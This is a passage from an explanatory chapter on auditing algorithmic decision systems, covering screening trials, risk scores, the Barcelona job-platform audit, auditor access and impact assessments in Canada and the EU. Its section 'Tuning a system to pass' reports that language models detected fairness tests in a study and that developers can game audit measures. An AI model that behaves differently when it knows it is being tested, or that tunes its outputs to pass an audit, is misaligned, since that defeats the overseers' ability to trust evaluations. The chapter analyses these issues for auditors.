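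The better detection rate is also weaker evidence of a health benefit than it looks. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with the software and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and finding them early may have helped, but others may never have caused harm.

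Either kind raises the detection rate. If the software had found 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, the rate would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338 / 431). A longer study that counted advanced cancers and deaths would give better evidence of whether women benefited.

Even so, this trial provides far stronger evidence for its system than the Wisconsin study does for its own, because it tested the whole process against the one it would replace. Unlike a red label, a suspicious mammogram also leads to an established series of steps, from further tests to treatment. The trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI product, and moderately or highly experienced radiologists. It collected no data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the software works equally well for every ethnic group.

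### What staff do with a score

In the invented benefit example, 180 of the 240 flagged requests were honest. If reviewers check each file carefully and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest requests, they refuse nine, but if they treat every flag as proof of fraud, they refuse all 180. Treating flags as proof is *over-reliance*, and it can change how much harm a system does without changing its AUC. DWP's blind reviews are one safeguard against it.

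Workload can make over-reliance worse. At a 20% threshold, a team with 240 hours can spend an hour on each flagged file. Lowering the threshold to 10% would flag 550 requests and leave 26 minutes for each. The lower threshold flags more fraud, but hurried reviewers may miss some of it, and they have more reason to trust the flag instead of checking the file.

Staff may also follow some scores and override others. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied this in Virginia, which introduced risk scores to help judges sentence people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that they tended to be lenient with young defendants, whose youth raised their risk scores. This wasn't necessarily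 a mistake, because many judges consider young people less to blame, and a sentence has purposes besides preventing reoffending.

Changing a model may not change decisions in the same way. Liu and colleagues cite an argument that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because staff who don't share those preferences may ignore the predictions altogether.

Giving a decision-maker a score sometimes changes little. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Across 1,891 cases, the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. However, a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect. If about a quarter of defendants had to pay cash bail, it would probably miss a change of less than 5 percentage points.

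Overriding a score can also improve on it. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child protection tool to show call screeners some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided. The shares of Black and white children referred for investigation differed by 9 percentage points when screeners made the decisions, and would have differed by 20 with the tool alone.

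An evaluator who tested only the software would have estimated a racial gap twice as large as the one in the county's decisions. But the smaller gap doesn't show that the screeners kept more children safe.

### More places or better predictions

Identifying people who need help achieves little if there is nobody to provide it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two screening tools for a national school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other checks their speech for signs of learning difficulties. Both showed technical promise but stalled before wider use, partly because of slow approvals, missing data and unclear arrangements for referring children to someone who could help.

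When a programme has too few places, its managers can spend money on choosing people better or on helping more of them. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a *prediction-access ratio*, the gain from a small increase in places divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. In the paper's simplest model, benefits follow a bell curve, and the average gain per member of the population is:

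gain = α × μ + γ × σ × φ(z)

Here α is the share of people who can get a place, μ is the average benefit and σ is the standard deviation of benefits. γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, so γ² is the share of the variation that the model explains. φ(z) is the height of a standard bell curve at the cutoff for the top α. The first term is the gain from assigning places by lottery, and the second is the extra gain from using predictions.

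Suppose a programme has places for 1% of the population (α = 0.01), and its model explains 4% of the variation in benefit, so γ is 0.2. Offering places to another 1% adds at least 16 times as much benefit as raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21. Perdomo's shortcut, γ / α, puts this ratio at 20. The programme should therefore add places unless they cost more than about 16 times as much as the improvement in prediction.

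But this compares doubling the number of places with raising the model's γ by only 5%. Doubling γ would double the second term, while doubling the number of places would raise it by 82%. More places would also raise the first term, so they may still be the better choice, but the advantage is much smaller than 16 to 1. In practice, doubling γ would be difficult because the model would have to explain 16% of the variation instead of 4%. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) points out that employment agencies already have large datasets, so better predictions usually require more detailed information about each jobseeker. Perdomo counts the loss of privacy as a drawback.

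The result applies only if most people would benefit from a place, the costs are known, and the model predicts benefit rather than just risk. For instance, it doesn't support hiring more fraud investigators, because an investigation doesn't benefit an honest claimant.

Data from Germany support the case for more capacity. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used records of 274,515 jobseekers to predict how long people would stay unemployed. Their model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. Using the model, caseworkers would find 28% of these long-term cases by screening 10% of jobseekers, 56% by screening 25%, and three-quarters by screening about 40%.

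When capacity was no larger than the group at risk, screening an extra 10% of jobseekers generally found more long-term cases than improving the model so that it explained 25% of the variation. However, this measure counts the people found, whether or not anything then helps them. Screening everyone would produce a perfect score even if caseworkers had no jobs or training to offer.

How an agency ranks people also affects who misses out when places are scarce. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used shelter data from a North American city to model a policy of housing families before single adults. With homes for only 5% of people in shelters, 5.5% of refugees would get one, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. The gap is only 1.1 percentage points, but refugees would have about 26% better odds. Reserving 70% of homes for families and 30%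 for single adults would cut this advantage to 13%.

Moon and Guha warn that relative gaps can become "explosive" when resources are scarce. This happens only with a strict ranking and a group that has very few members near the top, so the effect in their example is much milder. The model doesn't measure how much more families need housing, so it can't show whether even this smaller gap is unfair.

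### Choosing a comparison

The same system can look impressive or unnecessary depending on what it is compared with. For a clinic deciding whether to adopt the Swedish software, the right comparison is the clinic's current process, in which two radiologists read every image. DWP compared its model with random selection, which is a weaker test because a short list of written rules might beat random selection by just as much.

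Perdomo and colleagues tested a simpler alternative in Wisconsin. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about students' schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Each model then picked the 11% of students it considered least likely to graduate, the same share that Wisconsin marks red. The first row of this table uses the state's overall graduation rate:

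| How to choose 11% of students | Share who did not graduate on time |
|---|---|
| Lottery | About 10% |
| Facts about schools and districts | 32% |
| Those facts plus facts about individual students | 39% |

Using only facts about schools and districts gave about three-quarters of the improvement over a lottery. The researchers argue this is good enough. If help raises every chosen student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping about 7,150 students in a year group produces 358 extra graduates with either model.

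That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both sets of students. If help instead enabled one in eight of those who would otherwise not graduate to do so, using the individual model would produce about 349 extra graduates and using the school model 286. The researchers reply that students chosen by the school model have better attendance and test scores, so they may respond better to help. Settling this requires measuring the effect of the help itself. The table also has no row for counsellors' own choices, which an agency would need to see before replacing their judgement with either model.

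In the German study, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper was only 1% to 8% less successful than the larger model at finding long-term cases. Caseworkers could follow the tree by hand and explain it to a jobseeker, and the agency could spend the money it saved on screening more people.

An agency should also consider not targeting individuals. Moon and Guha suggest that a lottery can be a fairer procedure, but may be hard to defend when some applicants need help much more urgently than others. The agency could also help whole schools. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and smaller classes there would reach those students without anyone scoring them. But the other 90% of dropouts attend schools where dropping out is less concentrated, and a school-level policy could easily miss a struggling student in a successful school.

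## Auditing a system in its setting

Learning what Wisconsin's counsellors did after seeing a red label requires an *audit*, because no test of the model could have shown it. An audit compares a system, or the process around it, with a stated standard, such as a law, an agency's own policy or a limit on error rates. *Data Patching* (2026) notes that the choice of standard matters because a formal audit can still miss problems with accuracy, disability or the experience of applicants.

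A *model test* feeds inputs to the software and examines its outputs, while a *contextual audit* examines the whole system in use, including its data, software, staff, procedures and results. For example, a test of the Universal Credit advances model would show which requests it flags. A contextual audit would also cover how employees handle flagged requests, how long claimants wait, and what happens to people who are refused.

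### Who carries out the audit

*Internal auditors* work for the organisation that builds or uses the system, *commissioned auditors* are outsiders it pays, and *independent auditors* work for neither the vendor nor the deployer. DWP's fairness assessment was internal, while ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was independent.

Internal auditors usually see more of a system than outside auditors do. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that internal auditors can inspect training data and unfinished models, and can recommend abandoning a product before it harms anyone. But they share the interests of their employer, who can ignore their findings. Commissioned auditors may have similar access but depend on the client for their fee.

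*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) says that organisations usually give independent auditors access on their own terms, and that poor access is largely to blame for disputes like the one over COMPAS. The second claim seems too strong, because both sides in that dispute had correct figures and disagreed about which error rate mattered, which more data would not have settled.

### Five ways to leave out the setting

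*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" that people can fall into when they treat fairness as a property of software alone.

An audit falls into the *framing trap* when it leaves out part of the system that produces the result. Suppose a bail tool flags 30% of defendants in each of two groups, and judges detain only people it flags. If judges release 10% of the flagged defendants in one group and 40% in the other, they detain 27% of the first group and 18% of the second. An audit of the tool alone would confirm the developer's promise of equal flagging rates but miss the difference in detention rates, which is what matters to defendants.

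The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a different context. A developer might take code that equalises false positive rates in bail decisions and use it to screen résumés. In bail, a false positive can lead to jailing someone who was safe to release. In hiring, a false positive gives an unsuitable applicant an interview, which is less serious than rejecting a suitable one. The code would work as designed but equalise the less important error. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

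The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. An American guideline treats a disparate impact ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign in hiring, and computer scientists have turned this threshold into a definition of unfairness. In law, a low ratio is only the first step. The employer can argue that its test is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can reply that an equally effective test would exclude fewer people.

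The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. A sentencing score measures how dangerous someone is, but Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishment, including deterrence and rehabilitation. Judges may start to give more weight to dangerousness because it has a score. The effect is hard to predict, however, and judges in Virginia seemed to use their scores less over time.

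The *solutionism trap* is assuming that the solution to a problem must involve technology. An auditor who only compares versions of a tool for predicting missed hearings won't consider helping defendants get to court.

The main difficulty in auditing a system in its setting is deciding what to leave out, since a court's setting includes policing, housing and bus timetables. At a minimum, an audit should include everyone who can change what happens to the person being scored. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model everything, and suggest including at least one technical and one social element. That is too lenient, because an audit of only the bail tool and the clerk who enters the data would qualify while ignoring the judge.

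### The steps of a contextual audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, developed an influential method for internal audits called SMACTR: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. ("Artifacts" are mostly documents.) It is meant for products that have not yet launched. An audit of a system in use can follow a similar order:

1. **Fix the scope and criteria.** The auditor states which decisions, groups and harms the audit covers, and what result would count as a failure. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal is close enough. An auditor who answers only after seeing the results can choose a limit that the system happens to meet.
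2. **Map the decision points.** These are all the places where a person or a program can change the outcome. For advances, they include automatic approval, the flag, the employee's review and the appeal. SMACTR borrows a method from safety engineering in which auditors list how each step could fail, then rate each failure by likelihood and severity to decide what to test first.
3. **Obtain records.** The auditor needs scores, thresholds, overrides, complaints and outcomes, including those of people the system did not select. If the agency keeps no record of a step, that is itself a finding.
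4. **Test each stage.** Small gaps can add up. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage has a ratio above 0.80, but women reach the end at only 73% of the men's rate.
5. **Interview staff and affected people.** Employees can explain why they override a score, and claimants can describe problems that no log contains, such as giving up on an appeal. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's government AI register, notes that outputs alone are often not enough when workflows are undocumented. SMACTR includes interviews too, but mainly with the people who build the product.
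6. **Report.** The report should give the raw counts, the methods, the access the auditor had and anything the auditor could not test.
7. **Follow up.** Someone must be responsible for each repair by a set date, and the auditor should then repeat the failed tests.

### An audit of a job service in Barcelona

Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, search the commercial platform TalentClue to find candidates for local employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits this process using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a candidate can appear many times.

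The audit divides the process into seven stages and identifies what the agency can't see at each:

| Stage | Who or what shapes the result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receiving the vacancy | Employer | Any set procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| 2. Assigning an analyst | Agency | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Choosing search terms | Analyst | A record of the terms |
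| 4. Searching | TalentClue | The matching and ranking logic |
| 5. Returning profiles | TalentClue | A record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlisting | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting people |
| 7. Interviewing and hiring | Employer | Systematic data on what happened next |

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less even:

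| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

Women were also paired with vacancies whose minimum salaries averaged €1,147 less than those for men, and women's vacancies were lower-paid in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates (3.5%), compared with 11.9% of men's entries. No candidates were over 55, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

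TalentClue's matching logic, the weights it gives to different facts and any fairness tests it has run are secret from both the agency and the auditor. Its search filters include sex and age, and nobody records when analysts use them, so the agency can't rule out that an analyst searched only for men.

### How well the Barcelona findings hold up

Men and women were hired in proportion to their numbers, and Galdón-Clavell argues from this that an audit of the model alone would have passed the system. But hiring figures also reflect the choices of analysts and employers, so they don't test the model. Testing TalentClue would require comparing the candidates it returned with those it left out, but there is no record of the latter. The data do show that checking only the final stage can miss a gap at an earlier one. That gap was sometimes visible even in overall figures, as in 2017, when shortlisting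 rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points.

Equal hiring after unequal shortlisting is worth investigating. If analysts shortlist 12% of male applicants and 9% of female applicants, but employers hire the same share of all male and female applicants, shortlisted women must be a third more likely than shortlisted men to get the job. Analysts may be holding women to a higher standard, or employers may prefer women. Telling these explanations apart would require data on candidates' qualifications and reliable records of employers' decisions, and the audit had neither.

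The missing data on qualifications also limits what the ratios mean. Suppose analysts ignored sex and shortlisted 20% of candidates with the required experience and 2% of everyone else. If 41% of the men's entries and 30% of the women's met the requirement, the mid-salary rates would match the reported ones. But if the women were better qualified than the men, the true gap would be larger than the one reported. The audit can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, which is one of its stated limitations.

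According to the audit, 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. If the same is true of mid-salary entries, and half of those without a gender belong to women, these women would have to be shortlisted 6.4 percentage points more often than the men whose gender is missing for the gap to disappear, which seems unlikely. But the audit also lists more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leaves at most about 3% without a gender, so the 24% may refer to something other than entries.

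Another figure can't be right as printed. The audit reports that 0.077% of the 242 non-EU candidates were forwarded to employers, which is about a fifth of one person. Galdón-Clavell calls the results on origin indicative only, and they should carry little weight until someone corrects the figures.

The audit tests dozens of subgroups and reports no correction for multiple comparisons. This hardly matters for the largest gaps, because with 10,000 mid-salary entries for each sex, chance alone would almost never produce a difference of two percentage points. A bigger problem is that the tests apparently count each entry as a separate person, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

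The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is also too close to 0.80 to tell whether the true ratio is below that benchmark. Even if every entry were a different person, reliably distinguishing 0.786 from 0.80 would take about 270,000 entries for each sex, more than the whole dataset contains. There is strong evidence that women were shortlisted less often than men, but not that the ratio was below 0.80. The benchmark also comes from American guidelines and has no equivalent in Spanish or EU law.

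The absence of people over 55 is probably at least partly a data problem. Biased searches would leave fewer older candidates on a shortlist, but they would be unlikely to remove every older person from the register, whereas a rule that deleted or cut off ages would. The audit mentions this possibility but still describes the result as "structural exclusion". The agency could settle the question by checking whether anyone over 55 has an account.

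Between 2017 and 2022, the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 points to 1.3. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap even if nothing became fairer. Assuming equal numbers of entries from men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have halved to about 3.3 points. Lower rates therefore explain roughly three-fifths of the narrowing, and the rest reflects an improvement in women's relative position. The five-year ratios in the table may therefore describe the early years better than the system in 2022.

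Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, sells audits, and the paper recommends continuous evaluation supported by outside providers. An EU research grant paid for this audit and limited it to bias. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but it would be useful for another team to repeat the analysis. The findings about missing records don't depend on the disputed statistics and are the easiest to act on. Barcelona Activa could start logging search terms and filters without waiting for TalentClue to disclose anything.

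### What auditors need to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. *Black-box* access lets an auditor submit inputs and see the outputs. *White-box* access opens up the model's inner workings. *Outside-the-box* access covers the material around the model, such as its data, source code and documentation. For decision systems, it helps to separate what each source of evidence can establish:

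| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for chosen inputs | Whether changing one fact, such as a name, changes the result | How often the system is wrong about real people |
| Code and model | Which inputs count, and where unusual failures may occur | Whether the outcome label is valid |
| Individual data with scores and outcomes | Error rates and calibration for each group | Errors among people whose outcomes nobody observed |
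| Documents, logs and interviews | Why the agency chose a label or threshold, and when staff override it | Whether the software works as described |

Casper and colleagues argue that audits need more than a system's outputs, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from a filter placed after it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because the same test still works after a developer changes the model's design. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

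Auditors can sometimes learn more from a system's scores and data about the people it scored than from its software. The researchers who found that a hospital tool underestimated Black patients' needs relied on scores and medical records. They could have learned from the code that the tool predicted costs, but not how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score.

### Testing without handing over the data

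Agencies often deny auditors access because they want to protect people's privacy or a vendor's trade secrets. Remote testing can address much of this concern. The auditor sends a test program to a secure computer that holds the model and the records, and receives only the totals. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it.

Totals can still reveal something about individuals in small groups. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding random noise to each count. A smaller value of the setting ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. In a standard method, the noise added to each cell of a confusion matrix has a standard deviation of 1.41 / ε. If the system flagged 28 of the 40 true cases in a group, its true positive rate is 70%. With ε at 1, the noise typically moves that rate by about 3 points, which is small compared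 with the existing margin of error of 14 points. With ε at 0.1, the noise typically moves it by about 27 points, which makes the test useless.

Sharing altered records about individuals is riskier. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and found that removing or anonymising parts of individual records could greatly increase errors in fairness measures. *Synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the real ones, may fail to represent unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities. A deployer could therefore appear to cooperate while supplying data that hide unfairness. Remote tests on the original records avoid this, provided the auditor can check that the records are complete.

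### Tuning a system to pass

Developers who know the test can improve the result without improving the system. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could change a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Developers could also exploit the measure. Suppose a company shortlists 100 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. Adding 20 women to the shortlist without interviewing them would raise the ratio to 0.80.

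Auditors can make an audit harder to game by keeping some tests secret, comparing test results with a random sample of live decisions, and following people through to the final stage of the decision process.

Systems built on language models, which generate text in response to written instructions, may also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models sets of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also varied in quality. This is a good reason to disguise tests, but it doesn't show that the models changed their answers to look fair, because they also gave tied rankings to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

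### Language models without a stable score

A conventional risk model gives the same person the same score each time, and an agency can set a threshold on that score. A language model might return a number, a yes or no, or a ranking, and its answer can depend on how someone asks.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. They created versions with qualifications added or removed, so they knew which should rank higher. They then asked the models for judgements in six formats, including a shortlisting decision, a score out of 100 and a comparison of two candidates.

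For each model, the researchers calculated the score that best separated the résumés it would shortlist from those it would reject. These cutoffs were 53, 56, 73 and 73. Two of the models would therefore usually shortlist a résumé they scored at 60, while the other two would usually reject it. Even within one model, a lower score did not always change the decision. One model lowered its average score for a software engineer's résumé from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but still shortlisted it every time.

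The order of candidates also mattered. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite, a small advantage for the candidate listed first. The studies used different models and tasks, so an employer can't correct for order with a general rule. It has to test its own system, or run each comparison in every order and average the results.

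Vohra and Ravikiran found no difference between demographic groups in hiring, lending or medical triage that remained statistically significant after correction for 36 tests, though they were less able to rule out small ranking gaps in lending and triage than in hiring. The effect of listing order on the rankings was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error. An audit that always lists one group first could easily mistake an order effect for bias.

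Many of these audits change only the name, so they miss other clues to ethnicity and gender that remain even in résumés without names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 4,100 anonymised résumés in a Singapore setting. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from hobbies and activities, and they favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could often infer applicants' backgrounds even when the listed languages were identical.

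Results for one model may not apply to another. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name. The only model from 2023 favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured them, and several favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. One older model is weak evidence of a trend, but the direction of bias in an employer's system could reverse because a vendor switched models.

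Buyers can't yet rely on standard tests instead of auditing a system in its setting. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for "agents", language-model systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The researchers looked for benchmarks that test a whole process, use realistic tasks, apply to public-sector work, and report both cost and fairness. None met all of these criteria, and only 1.9% reported any measure of fairness.

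Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers and checked its labels against a sample they labelled by hand. They argue that the human labels were generally stricter, so the model is unlikely to have missed a suitable benchmark. But people were less strict about public-sector relevance, which they found in 23.5% of the sample, compared with 15.2% for the model. The review could therefore have overlooked a good benchmark, but that would not explain such a large shortage of fairness measures.

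An auditor should fix the model version, the instructions, the answer format and the order of candidates, and then submit each file repeatedly. If a résumé passes 14 times out of 20, the applicant has about a 70% chance of passing on any given run. The auditor can use this pass rate as a score and compare it across groups. If any of the fixed settings change, the auditor needs to repeat the test.

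### Periodic audits and continuous monitoring

Galdón-Clavell uses the narrowing gap in Barcelona to argue for continuous monitoring. An audit of 2017 alone would have found a large gap, and an audit of 2022 alone a small one, but neither would have shown that the gap was narrowing.

Barcelona Activa has enough data to check large groups monthly. It averages about 8,300 entries a month, or roughly 4,100 for each sex. With a shortlisting rate of 9%, a monthly check would probably detect a gap of 1.8 percentage points between the sexes if the entries were independent. The 6.5-point gap of 2017 would have shown up almost immediately.

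Frequent checks also produce false alarms, just as testing many groups does. If a system is fair on one measure, testing that measure monthly at the 5% level still has a 46% chance of producing at least one alarm in a year. The agency would need either a stricter limit or a rule that an alarm must recur before anyone acts on it. It would also need someone with the authority to change or stop the system when an alarm does recur.

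The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but deployers hold much of the data. TalentClue can't follow what analysts do outside its platform, and Barcelona Activa can't see how the platform ranks people. A contract requiring each to share the information the other needs would help, as would letting an outside auditor inspect both.

Monitoring works only for outcomes that someone records and groups that are large enough. It would not reveal that a cost label understates illness, or why analysts reject people. Non-binary candidates had 285 entries in five years, fewer than five a month, so a monthly chart of their shortlisting rate would be mostly noise. An auditor would have to combine several years of their records and talk to them.

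## Impact assessments before and during use

Before its analysts first searched TalentClue, Barcelona Activa could have discovered that nobody would record their search terms. An *impact assessment* is meant to find such problems early. It is a documented analysis, normally made before deployment, of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Unlike an audit of a system in use, it is largely a forecast, and if the agency never updates it, it describes only the system the agency expected to have.

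Two other assessments have confusingly similar names. EU privacy law requires a *data protection impact assessment* for risky uses of personal data. According to the law firm Freshfields, this deals with risks to personal data, while a fundamental rights assessment also covers matters such as access to justice. A *conformity assessment* is a check on a product. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it means demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hiring platform could pass that check even if an agency using it let analysts filter candidates by sex.

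### The 2018 proposal

Much of the current debate goes back to a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, took as their model the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies write before major projects. Under their proposal, a public agency would:

1. publish its definition of an automated decision system, which should cover people and data as well as software;
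2. list every system it uses or plans to use, with its purpose and reach;
3. assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and plan how to deal with them;
4. explain how outside researchers will get access after deployment;
5. invite public comments, and let people challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court;
6. repeat the process regularly, for example every two years.

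The agency would make its disclosures before deciding to use a system, even a free one. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police at no charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment would have led to a more rigorous review and possibly a rejection. That is plausible, but the case is better evidence for the value of publicity than for the value of assessments, because journalists made the system public.

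Their other example, Seattle, is less encouraging. The city required its agencies to disclose surveillance technology and write impact reports on it. By March 2018 it had begun publishing a list, but agencies had not started the reports on technology they already used.

### How Canada's questionnaire works

Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems since April 2019. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport departments and the national police are among those that have done so. A department completes an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final results. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

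The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
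| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the department's risk score. It then uses the result, as a percentage of 169, to determine the impact level.

Higher levels bring stricter requirements. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says that every system above Level I needs a peer review. The last two columns of this table follow the directive as Canada first issued it in 2019:

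| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | No | Software or a person | None |
| II | 26–50% | Yes | Software or a person | None |
| III | 51–75% | Yes | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Yes | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a project has 92 risk points. With anywhere from 0 to 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction, so its score is 54% and it is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its risk score falls to 78.2, or 46%, which is Level II. Under the 2019 rules, that one extra point would have allowed software to make the final decision.

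Unknown answers can also lower the level, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the same department didn't know the answers behind eight of its 92 risk points, its score would fall to just under 50%, which is Level II even without any mitigation. Completing the questionnaire again before launch should fill some gaps, but a department may still not know how the system performs for small groups.

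Adding up points can also hide severe harm. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and zero in every other area, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is rated "moderate impact". Few real systems would score zero everywhere else, but a system with those 60 points would need 27 more from the other areas to reach Level III. The questions about data count slightly more than the questions about what happens to people.

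### What a published impact level leaves out

The impact level is another summary number. It is useful for deciding how much scrutiny a project needs, but it does not measure how often the system is wrong. If a department lowered its threshold, the system would flag more honest people, but the department's answers about its data, algorithm and type of decision would probably stay the same, and so would the level.

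The published results also include the reasons for the rating. Some of the tool's questions concern expected performance and how well the system works for clients with different and overlapping identities, and a department could use its answers to report true and false positive rates for each group. But the data quality questions cover the department's processes for keeping data representative and unbiased, and a department can have such processes without knowing whether they work. An applicant would learn much more from a confusion matrix for each large group, with the number of cases.

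People consulted on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (DADM) asked for a public register of systems, stronger oversight and better assessments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. They also asked the government to examine whether its existing requirements were effective.

### Europe's fundamental rights assessment

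The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists the deployers that must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using a high-risk AI system. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess most of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, such as hiring, education and public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must also carry out an assessment when they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer screening its own applicants does not have to carry out this assessment.

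The assessment has six parts. If TalentClue's matching counts as high-risk AI, Barcelona Activa might have to write something like this:

| Required content | Barcelona Activa's case |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The seven stages from vacancy to hiring |
| For how long and how often | The length of the contract and the number of searches |
| Who is likely to be affected | Jobseekers, including women, non-binary people and those over 55 |
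| Specific risks of harm | Passing over qualified people because of sex or age |
| Human oversight | Who checks the analysts' searches and shortlists |
| What to do if harm occurs | Who can disable a search filter, and how a candidate complains |

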